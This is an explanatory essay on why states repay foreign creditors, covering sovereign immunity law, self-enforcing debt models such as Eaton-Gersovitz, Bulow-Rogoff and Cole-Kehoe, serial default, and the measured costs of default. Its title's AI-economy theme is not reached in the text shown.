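# Why states repay foreign creditors, when they seize foreign property, and what this suggests about human claims on an AI-run economy

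## Why a debt owed by a state is hard to enforce

Sovereign debt is money that a national government has borrowed from its own citizens or from lenders abroad. Governments raise much of it by selling bonds, which are promises to pay interest and return the principal on fixed dates. Investors trade these bonds in the world's oldest and largest bond market. Governments had more than 45 trillion dollars of debt securities outstanding at the end of 2018, according to *Sovereign Debt*, a survey from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Martinez, Roch and colleagues (2022).

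When a firm stops paying a lender, a court can seize the firm's property. If the firm owes more than it owns, the court can wind it up and divide what remains among the creditors. Nobody can wind up a country, so a government that refuses to pay a foreign lender goes on governing. It keeps its land, ports and tax offices, and no higher authority can make it pay.

Lenders lend to states although the debts are hard to enforce, and most governments pay most of the time, sometimes under extreme strain. Gelpern and Panizza (2022), in *Enough Potential Repudiation*, a review of the legal and economic research, observed that Ukraine was insisting on making its bond payments in the spring of 2022, during an invasion. When Covid-19 struck in 2020, forecasters predicted dozens of defaults. Six governments defaulted that year, a record, and two more did in 2021. Mitchener and Trebesch (2021), in *Sovereign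 Debt in the 21st Century*, found that only about 20% of episodes of severe debt distress over the previous two decades ended in default.

### Sovereign immunity

Sovereign immunity is the legal rule that shields a state and much of its property from the courts of other states. In the nineteenth century, English judges treated it as nearly absolute. *State Immunity and English Courts* (2020) quotes the Court of Appeal's reasoning in *The Parlement Belge* (1880) that every sovereign is independent, and that mutual respect leads each one to decline jurisdiction over a foreign sovereign's person and over property that a foreign state has set aside for public use. Under that rule, a lender holding an unpaid foreign bond could not sue the borrowing state unless it agreed to appear.

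Courts and legislatures narrowed the rule in the 1970s by separating what a state does as a ruler from what it does as a trader, an approach lawyers call restrictive immunity. According to *Disputes With States*, the Court of Appeal reasoned in the *Trendtex* case of 1977 that a government's political reasons for a commercial act do not make the act immune. The UK's State Immunity Act of 1978 put the restrictive rule into statute.

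The United States had legislated two years earlier, with the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976. The act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Jurisdictional Immunities of Foreign States* (2011), makes a foreign state immune from suit unless an exception applies. The two exceptions that matter most to lenders are a waiver by the state and commercial activity with a sufficient link to the United States, which includes an act elsewhere that has a direct effect there. Courts judge whether an activity is commercial by its nature, not its purpose, so a government that borrows to pay its army is still engaged in commercial activity. The UK Parliament's *State Immunity Act 1978* is more explicit and counts any loan as a commercial transaction.

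So a creditor can now sue a foreign state over an unpaid bond and win. Collecting is much harder, because both Acts have separate rules for seizing property, and those rules protect the state far more than the rules on lawsuits do.

Under the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to the immunity from attachment or execution*, a foreign state's property in the United States is immune from seizure by default, even after a creditor wins a judgment in New York. To seize it, the creditor has to show that the state uses the property for a commercial activity in the United States and meet one of several further conditions, such as showing that the state waived its immunity from seizure or used that same property in the dealings behind the claim. An embassy does not meet the commercial-use requirement. The central bank's own reserves, often the largest pool of money a government keeps abroad, are immune unless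 the bank or its government has explicitly waived the protection. Military property is also immune, and the statute has no waiver clause for it. The court must also wait a reasonable time after the judgment before it orders any seizure, and a state can move a bank balance out of the country in an afternoon.

A creditor in London faces much the same obstacles. It can seize a state's property only if the state has consented in writing to enforcement or the property is in commercial use. A clause in which the state agrees to be sued does not count as consent to seizure, and central bank property never counts as commercial. If the state's ambassador certifies that an asset is not in commercial use, the court accepts the certificate unless the creditor can prove otherwise. The creditor needs documents to do that, and the court may not fine a state for refusing to produce them.

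All this concerns property abroad, but Martinez and colleagues trace the difficulty of enforcement to property at home. A state can issue bonds under foreign law, which its own legislature cannot change, but most of the assets that could satisfy a foreign judgment are inside its borders, where it will not let anyone take them. Its own courts are no help to the creditor either, because the government can change the laws they apply. Foreign courts have issued more orders against state assets since the 1990s, but creditors have had limited success in collecting.

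The same power also makes a state's debt safer for some lenders. A government can tax, so it has a claim on the future income of everyone in its territory, which no private borrower can match. This is why banks and savers in a rich country regard their own government's bonds as the safest asset they can own. Whether a state's power makes its debt safe or unenforceable depends a good deal on who holds the debt and what the government would suffer by hurting them.

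### Default, repudiation, restructuring and expropriation

Economists use "sovereign default" broadly, for a state's failure to pay a debt on the agreed terms, including an exchange that leaves creditors worse off. Lawyers use the term more narrowly, for a breach of the contract, usually a payment still missing when the grace period ends. Gelpern and Panizza point out that late paperwork can be a default under the contract but have no economic significance, while an exchange that a majority of bondholders approves under the contract's procedure can cost investors a great deal without any breach.

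A restructuring is the exchange of old debt for new debt on easier terms, such as later payment, lower interest or a smaller principal. It usually follows a negotiation. Martinez and colleagues cite a count in which 38% of restructurings between 1978 and 2010 were preemptive, meaning that the government reached a deal before it missed a payment. Preemptive restructurings took 12 months on average, compared with 60 months for those that came after a missed payment.

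The definition of default can determine whether a country counts as an example or a counterexample. Colombia carried out a series of debt exchanges much like its neighbours', with large losses for its bank creditors, but had enough American support to present them as voluntary. Most studies treat it as the one large Latin American state that did not default in the 1980s.

Repudiation goes further than either, because the government declares that it does not owe the money at all. In an ordinary default, the government admits the debt and asks for more time or a discount. Economic models tend to blur this difference because the basic ones assume that a default wipes out everything the state owes, as if every default were a repudiation.

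Expropriation is a state's taking of private property, either openly or through taxes and rules that remove the property's value. Like default, it harms foreigners who have put money into a country, but they hold different things. A foreign bondholder has only a promise of payment, which the state, already holding the money, can break by doing nothing. A direct investor owns an asset inside the state's territory, such as a mine, an oil field or a power station that a foreign company built and runs. The state has to act to take the asset, and then has to operate it or find someone who can. It gains the asset's future income, which may fall after the takeover.

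The law also treats seized property differently. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act lifts immunity for property taken in violation of international law, but only if there is a commercial link to the United States. Either the property, or something the state received in exchange for it, must be in the country in connection with the state's business there, or a state agency that does business there must own or operate it. An oil field can't be moved to the United States, so a case over a seized field may depend on whether the national oil company does business there. *Shifting Sands for the Stateless Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act* (Curran, 2025) contrasts foreign owners with a state's own nationals, who cannot use this exception.

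### The self-enforcement condition

If courts can rarely compel a state to pay, a state that pays must do so out of self-interest. Economists describe promises kept for this reason as self-enforcing agreements. As *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) defines them, each party decides for itself whether to continue, and it stops if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of the gains from continuing. (Present value is what a future sum is worth today, after a discount for the wait.) No outside party rules on violations or sets damages, and a party that suffers a violation can only end the agreement. A later book chapter, *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987), opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep faith when doing so would be against his interest. The theory explains which promises such a ruler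 would still keep.

Applied to debt, the condition is that a state pays in a given year only if the payment is no larger than the present value of what it would lose by not paying:

$$R \le L, \qquad L = c_0 + \frac{c_1}{1+r} + \frac{c_2}{(1+r)^2} + \dots$$

Here $R$ is the payment due, $c_s$ is the loss the state expects $s$ years later because it did not pay, and $r$ is the rate at which the government discounts the future. The losses are net of any later payments the government avoids by defaulting, such as those remaining on a ten-year bond. They include only losses that matter to whoever makes the decision, which may differ from losses to the country.

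The condition also limits how much anyone will lend, since lenders can work it out in advance. Suppose that a default would cost a country 2 billion dollars a year for five years, starting a year after the default, and that its government discounts at 10%. When the loan comes due, that loss is worth about 7.6 billion dollars to the government, so it will pay any bill up to that size and refuse a larger one. Lenders who want 5% interest on a one-year loan will lend at most 7.2 billion, which grows to 7.6 billion with interest. A loan of 10 billion would come due at 10.5 billion and the government would default, so lenders who foresee this won't make the loan. They would refuse even if the country could easily repay 10.5 billion, because the limit depends on what it would lose by defaulting. A more impatient government can borrow even less. At a discount rate of 25%, the limit drops to about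 5.1 billion.

Defaults still happen, even though lenders can foresee all this, because nobody knows $L$ exactly. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the loss will turn out to be worth only 5 billion when repayment is due. Lenders can stay safe by advancing no more than 4.8 billion at 5%, or they can advance up to 6.5 billion at about 16.7% and accept that one time in ten they will get nothing. The extra interest, 11.7 percentage points here, compensates them for the risk of default. It is called the spread, meaning what a state pays over a borrower that lenders regard as safe.

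The argument now depends on what $L$ includes, and researchers have proposed several possible losses. A government that defaults may lose access to future credit, the loss on which the economists Eaton and Gersovitz based the field's founding model in 1981. It may also lose trade or have property seized abroad. In some periods, it also risked naval force from creditors' governments. Default may also hurt domestic banks that hold the government's bonds, and voters, who can remove the people responsible.

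### More debt than the theory predicts

This condition implies that the cost of default determines how much a country can borrow, as Bolton, Gulati and Panizza (2023) note in *Sovereign Debt Puzzles*. Economists can test the theory by putting a plausible cost into a model, computing the ceiling on debt, and comparing it with what states owe. Governments of low- and middle-income countries borrow far more than theories based on immunity predict, and Gelpern and Panizza describe the gap as persistent after four decades of refinements.

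If losing access to future credit were the only penalty for default, a country could borrow almost nothing. In the basic model, a country borrows to even out its consumption between good and bad years, and it loses that ability if it defaults. Standard estimates put a low value on smoother consumption, and Bolton and colleagues report that the resulting debt limits are close to zero.

Modellers therefore add a direct loss of output, on the assumption that a default makes the whole economy produce less for a while. In one textbook version, a country returns to the market after 6.5 years on average and loses 7% of its output while it is shut out. The output loss and the government's impatience were chosen so that the model would yield about 2.5 defaults per century and a debt of 60% of one quarter's output. That debt equals 15% of annual gross domestic product (GDP), which is less than states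 really carry. Nearly all of it comes from the output loss, since the model supports debt of 53% of quarterly output without any penalty to reputation and 59% with it.

Some of the gap could come from the models' assumption that a default cancels the whole debt, when real restructurings cancel only part of it. A state that expects to shed 40% of what it owes has less to gain from defaulting, so the same penalty might support a larger debt. Correcting for the type of bond, however, widens the gap. The models use bonds that fall due after a single period and carry no separate interest payments, and when researchers converted actual debts to a comparable form, they found that several emerging economies owed more than the official figures show. Short-sighted politicians don't explain the gap either. Their short-sightedness would make a government want to borrow too much, but it would also make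 the government less willing to repay, which ought to put lenders off.

Rich countries have the same immunities as poor ones, yet they borrow heavily from foreigners as well as residents, under their own laws and with few protections for the lender. Gelpern and Panizza therefore look beyond immunity to what they call authority, a government's power to make the rules for its own banks and markets and to bargain with other governments for access to theirs. A state with a large home market for its bonds and a credit line from a major central bank can avoid a default that another state with identical contracts could not.

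The output loss remains the weakest part of the standard account. The models need it to support debt of even 15% of GDP, but Bolton and colleagues concede that its cause is unclear.

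## Loss of future credit as a reason to repay

A ban on future borrowing may support little debt by itself, but it is an appealing explanation for repayment because it requires only that lenders refuse to lend again, without any court, warship or trade embargo.

### Why a government would fear exclusion

Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) argue in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* that a government repays because it expects to need another loan. A country may borrow to build things that earn more than the interest, or to soften a shock such as the oil price rises of the 1970s, but their argument rests mainly on unstable income. A country whose harvest fails can borrow to buy food and repay after a better harvest. If its government refuses to repay, private lenders never lend to it again, and the country goes hungry whenever a later harvest fails.

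The threat of losing future credit doesn't give a country reason to repay if it plans to borrow for some years and then stop. Its government would borrow while new loans exceeded payments on the debt, and repudiate the debt once payments exceeded new loans. Lenders who foresee this never lend to it. Fast growth can therefore weaken a country's incentive to repay, since a country that expects to be rich will have less need of lenders later.

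Suppose a country's income alternates between 1.2 in good years and 0.8 in bad ones. A lender who charges no interest takes 0.2 in each good year and gives 0.2 in each bad year, so the country consumes 1 every year. Its utility (the benefit it gets from a year's consumption) is the natural logarithm of that consumption, so an extra unit is worth more when consumption is low. The government multiplies next year's utility by a discount factor $\beta$, which is below 1, the following year's by $\beta^2$, and so on. A more impatient government has a lower $\beta$.

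When a payment comes due in a good year, the government compares two futures. If it pays, the country consumes 1 for ever, and its utility is $\ln 1 = 0$ each year. If it defaults, the country consumes 1.2 now, 0.8 next year, 1.2 the year after, and so on. So the government pays if

$$0 \ge \ln 1.2 + \beta \ln 0.8 + \beta^2 \ln 1.2 + \beta^3 \ln 0.8 + \dots$$

The same pair of terms repeats every two years, so only the sign of the first pair matters:

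$$\beta \ge \frac{\ln 1.2}{-\ln 0.8} = \frac{0.182}{0.223} \approx 0.82$$

A discount factor of 0.82 corresponds to a discount rate of about 22% a year, so even a rather impatient government would pay.

A government with a discount factor somewhat below 0.82 can still borrow, but less. At 0.75 it would default on a payment of 0.2 but would honour an arrangement with payments of up to about 0.115. Below about 0.67 it would default on any payment, so lenders would offer nothing. Eaton and Gersovitz call the limit on what a government can borrow the credit ceiling, and they saw the "country limits" that banks set on their lending as examples of it.

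The ceiling depends heavily on how much income varies. If income alternates between 1.1 and 0.9 instead, a government with a discount factor of 0.82 will honour payments of only about 0.002, because it loses so little from exclusion. Real economies are even steadier. In Latin America in the 1980s, output typically varied by about 4% around its average, a figure that *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (Kletzer and Wright, 1998) uses in its calculations. In the example, a country would give up about 2% of its consumption every year to eliminate swings of 20%, but less than 0.1% to eliminate swings of 4%. This small benefit explains why Bolton and colleagues reported debt limits close to zero.

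The example also assumes that income is predictable and that payments fall due only in good years, whereas payments on a real bond fall due whatever the harvest. Eaton and Gersovitz therefore expected most defaults to come when income was low and a government most needed the money. The record loosely fits this. CREI's *Lecture 1* (2016), teaching notes from an economics research centre in Barcelona, cites a count by Tomz and Wright in which 62% of defaults began with output below trend. But output was only 1.6% below trend on average, and its correlation with default was -0.08. Ecuador defaulted in 2008, when the price of its oil was high, and repaid in 2015, when the price was low.

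Lenders have not always refused to lend to defaulters either. Eaton and Gersovitz reported that North Korea, which never settled with its creditors after a default in the 1970s, could no longer borrow. But when Chile announced a rescheduling on its own terms in the early 1970s, the United States had difficulty enforcing a credit embargo against it. In *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default*, Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer (2009) noted that after several of the crises that began with Russia's default in 1998, governments seemed to return to the market faster than in earlier decades. Their survey found limited support for the idea that states repay mainly to avoid being shut out of credit markets.

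### The savings objection

A country that can't borrow may still be able to save. Eaton and Gersovitz mentioned foreign reserves and even irrigation dams as ways to prepare for a bad harvest without borrowing. But they thought that a government in default would risk losing any deposits it held abroad, and might have to keep its savings in gold, which earns no interest. They had in mind a recent case from late 1979, when banks impounded Iranian balances and offset them against Iran's debts to the banks.

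Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?*, asked what happens if the deposits are safe. In a good year, the same country owes its lender 0.2. Instead of repaying, the government deposits the 0.2 in a foreign bank at 5% interest, and the country still consumes 1. Next year, when income is 0.8, the government withdraws 0.21 and the country consumes 1.01. In the next good year it deposits 0.2 again. The country now consumes 1 in good years and 1.01 in bad ones, which is better than the 1 it would consume every year by repaying. Even a patient government, which the threat of exclusion would otherwise have persuaded to repay, therefore does better by defaulting.

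The lender in this example charges nothing. If it charged 5%, it would lend 0.2 in bad years and collect 0.21 in good years, leaving the country with 1 and 0.99 respectively. The country would gain 0.01 every year by defaulting and saving.

The general proof works in the same way. Let $D_t$ be what the state owes at the start of year $t$, let $P_t$ be its payment that year (negative when it borrows), and let $r$ be the interest rate. Let $D^*$ be the largest debt the state ever reaches. In the year of that peak, the state stops paying its lender and opens an account abroad. Each year it pays in

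$$P_t - \frac{r}{1+r}D^*$$

and withdraws money when this amount is negative. Its balance at the start of each year is then $D^* - D_t$, which can't fall below zero because $D^*$ is the peak. The state has reproduced everything the lender did for it, and it saves the interest on the peak debt every year for ever. In the example with a lender that charges 5%, the peak debt is 0.21 and the yearly saving is 0.01.

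Every debt contract that relies only on exclusion from future credit has such a moment, and lenders can foresee it, so they never make the first loan. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lending to small countries "must be supported by the direct sanctions available to creditors". Their companion article, *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (1989), based repayment on the creditor's power to interfere with the debtor's trade.

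The theorem needs several assumptions:

- A defaulter can save abroad at the market rate, and neither its old creditors nor the bank will take the money.
- If its income is uncertain, the defaulter can also buy contracts that pay out when times are bad. A plain deposit could run out in a long slump.
- Default costs the state nothing except its access to loans.
- The interest rate is higher than the economy's growth rate. Debt that grows with the economy has no peak in money terms, so the proof measures it against national income. The yearly saving then depends on the gap between the two rates.
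- The governments that follow will stick to the savings plan.

Because central bank reserves are immune from seizure, a defaulting government could plausibly keep its deposits safe from creditors. Panizza and colleagues note that some governments have placed assets with the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland, where the assets have additional legal protection. The insurance contracts are harder to find. An oil exporter can hedge against a fall in the oil price, but no market insures a country's whole income.

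### When the bank can cheat too

When the state deposits 0.2 with a foreign bank in a good year, it relies on the bank's promise to repay with interest. Kletzer and Wright asked what would happen if nobody could force the bank to keep that promise. In their model, a state with unstable income deals with one or more lenders for an unlimited number of years. All payments are voluntary, so each side pays only while it expects to gain from the relationship.

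Permanent exclusion from credit isn't a believable threat in this setting, because both sides would be better off if lending resumed after a default. Kletzer and Wright replace it with a shorter penalty, in which the lender pays out nothing until the state has made a payment large enough to give the lender the whole gain from resuming. The suspension may last only one year, but it leaves the state no better off than permanent exclusion would.

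A state that defaults on one bank cannot rely on a second to replace it. If the state deposits money with the second bank, that bank does best to keep it. If the second bank lends to the state first, the original lender can wait until that loan falls due and then offer to resume dealing with the state in return for a smaller payment. The state accepts and leaves the second bank unpaid. The second bank expects this, so it avoids the defaulter. Kletzer and Wright call this cheating the cheater and cite research that found similar conduct among medieval Maghribi traders.

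The mechanism works only if the government is fairly patient. Kletzer and Wright assume that output varies by 4% and that the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how much a country dislikes swings in consumption, is 4. (The logarithm in the example has a coefficient of 1.) Lending can then smooth some of the swings if the discount factor is above 0.92, and all of them if it is at least 0.96. With a coefficient of 3, those thresholds rise to 0.955 and 0.978.

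This account fits the history of lending better than permanent exclusion does. Most defaults have led to partial payments, reschedulings and new loans between the same parties. Kletzer and Wright also cite historical studies that found that foreign government loans, despite many defaults, earned average returns that compared well with those on bonds issued by the lenders' own governments.

The assumption about banks is harder to accept. If a bank in Zurich refused to return a government's deposit, the government could sue in Swiss courts and collect from the bank's assets, because sovereign immunity doesn't protect the bank. The model applies better to flexible, informal insurance, where a lender is supposed to help in a bad year but no contract specifies how much.

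In *Reputations and Sovereign Debt*, the economist Mark Wright looked at how banks treat each other. Banks that lend together need one another's cooperation, and a bank that takes on a defaulter's business can lose that cooperation. *Evidence for Relational Contracts in Sovereign Bank Lending* provides some support for this from bank loans to developing countries between 1973 and 1981. A bank may charge a past defaulter more simply because it expects another default. The study separates that effect from an additional charge meant as punishment, and presents evidence that banks did punish defaulters. Free competition should have removed the additional charge, because any one bank could have won the business by undercutting the others. But a surcharge deters only a government that expects to pay it. Eaton and Gersovitz pointed out that a government that plans to default again doesn't care what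 interest rate it has promised.

### A bad name in other dealings

Another way to defend reputation as a reason to repay is to accept that deposits are safe and ask what else a default might damage. Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, modeled two types of government. An honest government suffers so much from breaking a contract that it never does so, while a normal one weighs the gains against the losses. Outsiders can't tell at first which type they face, but if a government breaks a contract, they learn that it is normal.

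In the simplest version, the government deals only with bankers, who finance an investment project every second year. Cole and Kehoe call them Swiss bankers because they accept deposits from any government, whatever its record. If outsiders initially think the government is unlikely to be honest, it can borrow practically nothing, as in Bulow and Rogoff's theorem. Adding a second group of bankers with a second project makes no difference, because it doubles both the gain and the loss from default.

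Cole and Kehoe then add people, such as foreign oil companies or local shopkeepers, who work or invest in the country each year and trust the government not to tax away the proceeds. If the government defaults on the bankers, these people learn that it isn't honest and stop investing. With them in the model, the government can borrow as much as it could if it were able to bind itself to repay, even when outsiders think it very unlikely to be honest.

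The difference lies in how long each relationship remains useful. *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt* (Kehoe and Cole 1997) explains that a government that can save gets only transient benefits from good relations with bankers, because its savings soon serve the same purpose. Savings can't replace the revenue from a working oil field. In the two-income example, defaulting on the lender that charges 5% gains the country 0.01 a year. The prospect of losing another relationship worth clearly more than that each year would be enough to keep the government paying.

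Cole and Kehoe use the example of Peru, where President Alan García limited foreign debt payments to 10% of exports in 1985. He also revoked the foreign oil companies' contracts and eventually nationalized one of the companies. Capital flight accelerated, and in 1987 he announced a plan to nationalize banks and insurers. Investors clearly had reason to doubt his respect for property, but because he had also broken the oil contracts, the case can't show whether the debt policy alone would have frightened them. The theory works only if investors treat a default on bonds as a sign of how the government will treat a factory, and a government can have good reasons to treat the two differently.

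### Interest rates too low to make saving pay

In Bulow and Rogoff's argument, a country gains from default by earning interest on foreign deposits, so the gain shrinks as interest rates fall. If deposits pay no interest, the country in the example gets back the 0.2 it put in. It consumes 1 every year, as it did with the interest-free lender, and gains nothing by defaulting. If deposits lose 2% a year, it gets back 0.196 and does slightly worse than if it had repaid.

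*Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt* (Hellwig and Lorenzoni, 2009) models a whole economy in which a defaulter loses only the ability to borrow. Earlier models of a small country took the world interest rate as given, but in this one the rate depends on how much everyone can borrow. Tight borrowing limits leave savers with few places to put their money, which holds the rate down, and a low enough rate gives borrowers a reason to repay.

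The debt limits in this economy let a borrower refinance exactly its existing debt, year after year. Hellwig and Lorenzoni show that the outcome is equivalent to one with a rational bubble, an asset that people buy only because they expect to sell it to someone else later. Each lender can count on repayment because another lender will refinance the debt. The arrangement is fragile because a lender who doesn't expect anyone to refinance the debt has no reason to lend.

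Bulow and Rogoff's argument depends on the interest rate a defaulter could earn on its savings. A government may pay 9% on its bonds because lenders fear default, while its reserves earn 2%. In a growing economy, saving benefits the defaulter only if the return is above the growth rate, so their theorem is weaker in decades when safe assets pay little.

### Governments that would spend the savings

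The theorem assumes that the defaulting state will leave 0.2 in the bank after every good year and that its next government will not spend the money on its own supporters. The economist Manuel Amador disputes this assumption in *A Political Economy Model of Sovereign Debt Repayment*. In his model, parties alternate in office, and each cares most about spending while it holds power. A party that saves leaves money for its rivals to spend, so it saves too little or nothing. Default then leaves the country with unstable income and no savings, as Eaton and Gersovitz assumed.

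A simplified version fits the running example. Suppose a government gives full weight to the current year but counts everything from next year onwards at 40% of its value, because it may be out of office. Between later years it discounts by a factor of 0.95. It won't save at 5% interest, because setting aside a unit in a good year lowers its utility by 0.83 and the return adds only about 0.50 after discounting, even though the money arrives in a bad year. But it will pay the interest-free lender 0.2, because defaulting would raise its utility by 0.18 this year and the unstable income that followed would lower it by about 0.19 after discounting. It would both repay and refuse to save at any weight on the future between about 38% and 67%.

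This government would default at a weight of 30%, but Amador argues that a more moderate bias towards the present hurts saving more than it hurts repayment. A lender is useful to a government that can't trust its successors not to spend a deposit. On this argument, a country with a stable savings fund and a patient finance ministry should have less reason to repay.

### Lenders who learn what kind of government they face

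The political scientist Michael Tomz gave a different account of reputation in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007). In his account, each lender judges how willing a government is to pay, and charges more or refuses to lend if the government seems unwilling. Lenders don't need to agree on a punishment. Tomz calls governments "stalwarts" if they pay even in hard times, "fair-weathers" if they pay only in good times, and "lemons" if they default even when they could easily pay.

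On this account, lenders judge a payment by the circumstances in which it is made. Suppose they think a new government is equally likely to be any of the three types, and they expect good and bad years equally often. They would then put the chance that it will pay next year at 50%. If it pays in a good year, they can rule out a lemon, and the chance rises to 75%. If it pays in a bad year, it must be a stalwart, and the chance rises to 100%. If it defaults in a bad year, it could be a fair-weather or a lemon, and the chance falls to 25%. If it defaults in a good year, it must be a lemon, and the chance falls to zero. Real lenders are never so certain, but they should react most to conduct that surprises them.

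Tomz tested this against lending records from three centuries. If lenders are initially unsure whether a government will repay, one with no record should pay higher interest than one with a long history of repayment, and the difference should shrink as the new borrower keeps paying. He found this pattern in markets as far apart as eighteenth-century Amsterdam and nineteenth-century London. The pattern is hard to explain if lenders respond only to past defaults, since a new borrower hasn't defaulted on anyone. But it might arise partly because bad risks drop out of the market, so the borrowers who build long records are the safer ones.

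The Great Depression allowed a sharper test, because lenders expected many governments to stop paying. According to figures reproduced by Eaton and Gersovitz, at the end of 1935 interest was in default on 77% of American-held dollar loans to Latin America, including every loan to Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru, but on only 24% of the loans to Argentina. Tomz found that investors raised their opinion of governments that paid when default seemed likely, and Argentina was his leading case. Governments that defaulted amid the general collapse lost less standing than they would have in a boom.

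He also found little evidence that creditors colluded to deny loans to defaulters. This counts against Mark Wright's account, at least outside the bank lending of the 1970s. Bondholders did organize to negotiate, but lenders who had never dealt with the defaulter had their own reasons to be wary of it.

Tomz's evidence is better on how lenders set prices than on why governments pay. In Cole and Kehoe's simplest model, lenders also learn a government's type, but a government that can save abroad can borrow practically nothing. A better reputation matters only to a government that wants to keep borrowing, so Tomz still needs one of the replies to Bulow and Rogoff, or some other reason for a government to prefer loans to savings. Governments can also change type faster than his labels suggest. When Ecuador defaulted in 2008, President Rafael Correa called its foreign debt illegitimate and its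 bondholders monsters, which would mark his government as a lemon. Yet he was still president in 2015, when Ecuador repaid as a stalwart would.

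## Serial default and the measured costs of not paying

The theories of reputation disagree about what a government loses by defaulting, and economists have many defaults from which to measure it. In *This Time Is Different* (2009), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff counted at least 250 defaults on external debt between 1800 and 2009, and at least 68 on domestic debt.

A few countries account for a large share of sovereign defaults. According to *Explaining Why Investors Hold Sovereign Bonds with Default Risk*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Mexico has defaulted ten times since 1826, Venezuela nine, China eight, Greece seven and Russia four. Other states, including Canada, Australia and Thailand, have no external defaults on Reinhart and Rogoff's list.

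### Debt intolerance

Mexico and Thailand have very different repayment records. Mexico first defaulted in the 1820s, soon after independence, and its default in 1982 began the Latin American debt crisis. Its external debt was then about 47% of national income, a level many countries carry without trouble. Thailand's currency collapsed in 1997 and many of its banks and finance companies failed, but the government took a large IMF loan and kept paying its foreign creditors.

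Reinhart, Rogoff and Miguel Savastano called Mexico's condition "debt intolerance" in a 2003 paper of that name. They found that more than half of the defaults by middle-income countries since 1970 came when external debt was below 60% of national income. Argentina defaulted in 2001 with debt only slightly above 50%. They thought the safe limit might be as low as 15% for some countries.

They attribute serial default to weak tax systems and financial institutions, which a default weakens further, making another more likely. But weak tax collection alone could also explain repeated defaults, even if no default makes the next one more likely. Either way, a country can stop defaulting. France defaulted eight times between 1558 and 1788 and later became one of the safest borrowers in Europe.

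It is harder to see what the repeat defaulters gain from borrowing. Bolton and colleagues point out that higher debt goes with more volatility and more debt crises, but not with faster growth. If these countries borrowed to steady their consumption, as the basic model assumes, those with more debt should have steadier economies.

### Why lenders come back

Investors keep lending to repeat defaulters because it has been profitable. For *Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo*, Josefin Meyer, Reinhart and Christoph Trebesch collected prices of foreign-currency government bonds traded in London and New York from 1815 to 2016 and calculated what an investor would have earned by holding all of them, including those that went into default. According to the NBER summary, the average return after inflation was 6.77% a year, about the same as for shares. In most decades the average was between 5% and 10%,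 although returns were much lower between the world wars.

A bond can default fairly often and still be a good investment, because lenders charge for the risk in advance and rarely lose everything. Meyer and her co-authors found that the median haircut, the share of their claim's value that creditors lose in a restructuring, was below 50%. Suppose a safe one-year bond pays 3% and a risky government promises 8%. If the government has a 5% chance of defaulting with a 45% haircut, the lender can expect to earn about 5.6%, well above the safe return.

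Serial default is therefore compatible with a working credit market. But the returns are higher than needed to cover the average loss, which Meyer and her co-authors found hard to square with the standard models. Returns may be this high because governments tend to default together, in years when the lenders' other investments do badly. Investors would want higher returns for holding bonds that fail at such times.

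The surcharge also weakens the incentive to repay if a government pays much the same rate whatever it does. Older studies found that past defaulters paid only slightly more than other borrowers. Eberhardt (2021), in *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, cites later work by Luis Catão and Rui Mano that accounted for how often and how recently each country had defaulted. They found a larger penalty in the first years after a defaulter returned to the market, about 2.5 percentage points in their historical sample and 3.5 in their modern one. Larger haircuts also seem to lead to higher spreads.

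Even a surcharge of 3.5 percentage points may not deter default much. Suppose a country defaults on 10 billion dollars, gets a 40% haircut and later borrows another 10 billion. It has saved 4 billion, and the surcharge costs it 350 million a year. The surcharge would have to last more than eleven years to use up the saving, even if the government didn't discount the later payments.

### How long lenders stay away

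Market exclusion is the period after a default in which a state cannot borrow from private lenders abroad. Gaston Gelos, Ratna Sahay and Guido Sandleris measured it for developing countries between 1980 and 2000. They counted a government as back in the market once it sold a bond or took a syndicated bank loan that increased its debt. By this measure, exclusion lasted roughly four to five years after defaults in the 1980s, but under two years after those in the 1990s. They also found, as Eberhardt notes, that frequent defaults did little to reduce a country's access to credit if it settled with its creditors fairly quickly.

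Christine Richmond and Daniel Dias found that regaining market access took longer when they measured it by the net flow of money from private lenders. They counted a country as having partial access once the flow turned positive, and full access once it exceeded 1% of GDP. On average, partial access took between five and six years and full access more than eight. A government that sells one small bond has regained access by the first study's measure, but may be years away from full access by the second.

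The comparison between decades also depends on when the count of years of exclusion starts and when the data end. Lenders took most of the 1980s to settle with Latin America, so counting from the default rather than the settlement adds years of negotiation. Data that end in 2000 can't show a long exclusion after a default in 1998. And none of these measures can distinguish a government that lenders have turned away from one that doesn't want to borrow, perhaps because it is running a surplus or because interest rates are high everywhere.

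Still, these spells would remain temporary under any plausible correction. They look more like the suspension that Kletzer and Wright described than the permanent exclusion in Eaton and Gersovitz's model.

### Output, poverty and health

The standard models explain repayment mainly by the output a country would lose if it defaulted, so their explanation depends heavily on the size of that loss. Eduardo Borensztein and Ugo Panizza estimated it in *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (2009) by comparing yearly growth across countries, adjusting for other influences on growth. They found that growth was two to three percentage points lower in the first year of a default, with no clear effect after that.

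Yearly figures can hide whether output fell before or after a default. If output falls from January to June and the government defaults in July, the fall is recorded in the year of the default. Eduardo Levy Yeyati and Panizza therefore used quarterly figures for emerging economies in *The Elusive Costs of Sovereign Defaults* (2011). They found that output fell before the default, reached its lowest point in the quarter of the default, and then began to grow.

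One reading is that recessions cause defaults and defaults do little harm. Levy Yeyati and Panizza suggested another, that the harm comes from the expectation of default, because firms stop investing and savers move their money abroad when they see one coming. This would be a cost of default, but it may do little to make a government pay. By the time the government decides, much of the damage has happened, and paying can't undo it. The $L$ in the condition $R \le L$ should therefore include only losses that the government can still avoid by paying.

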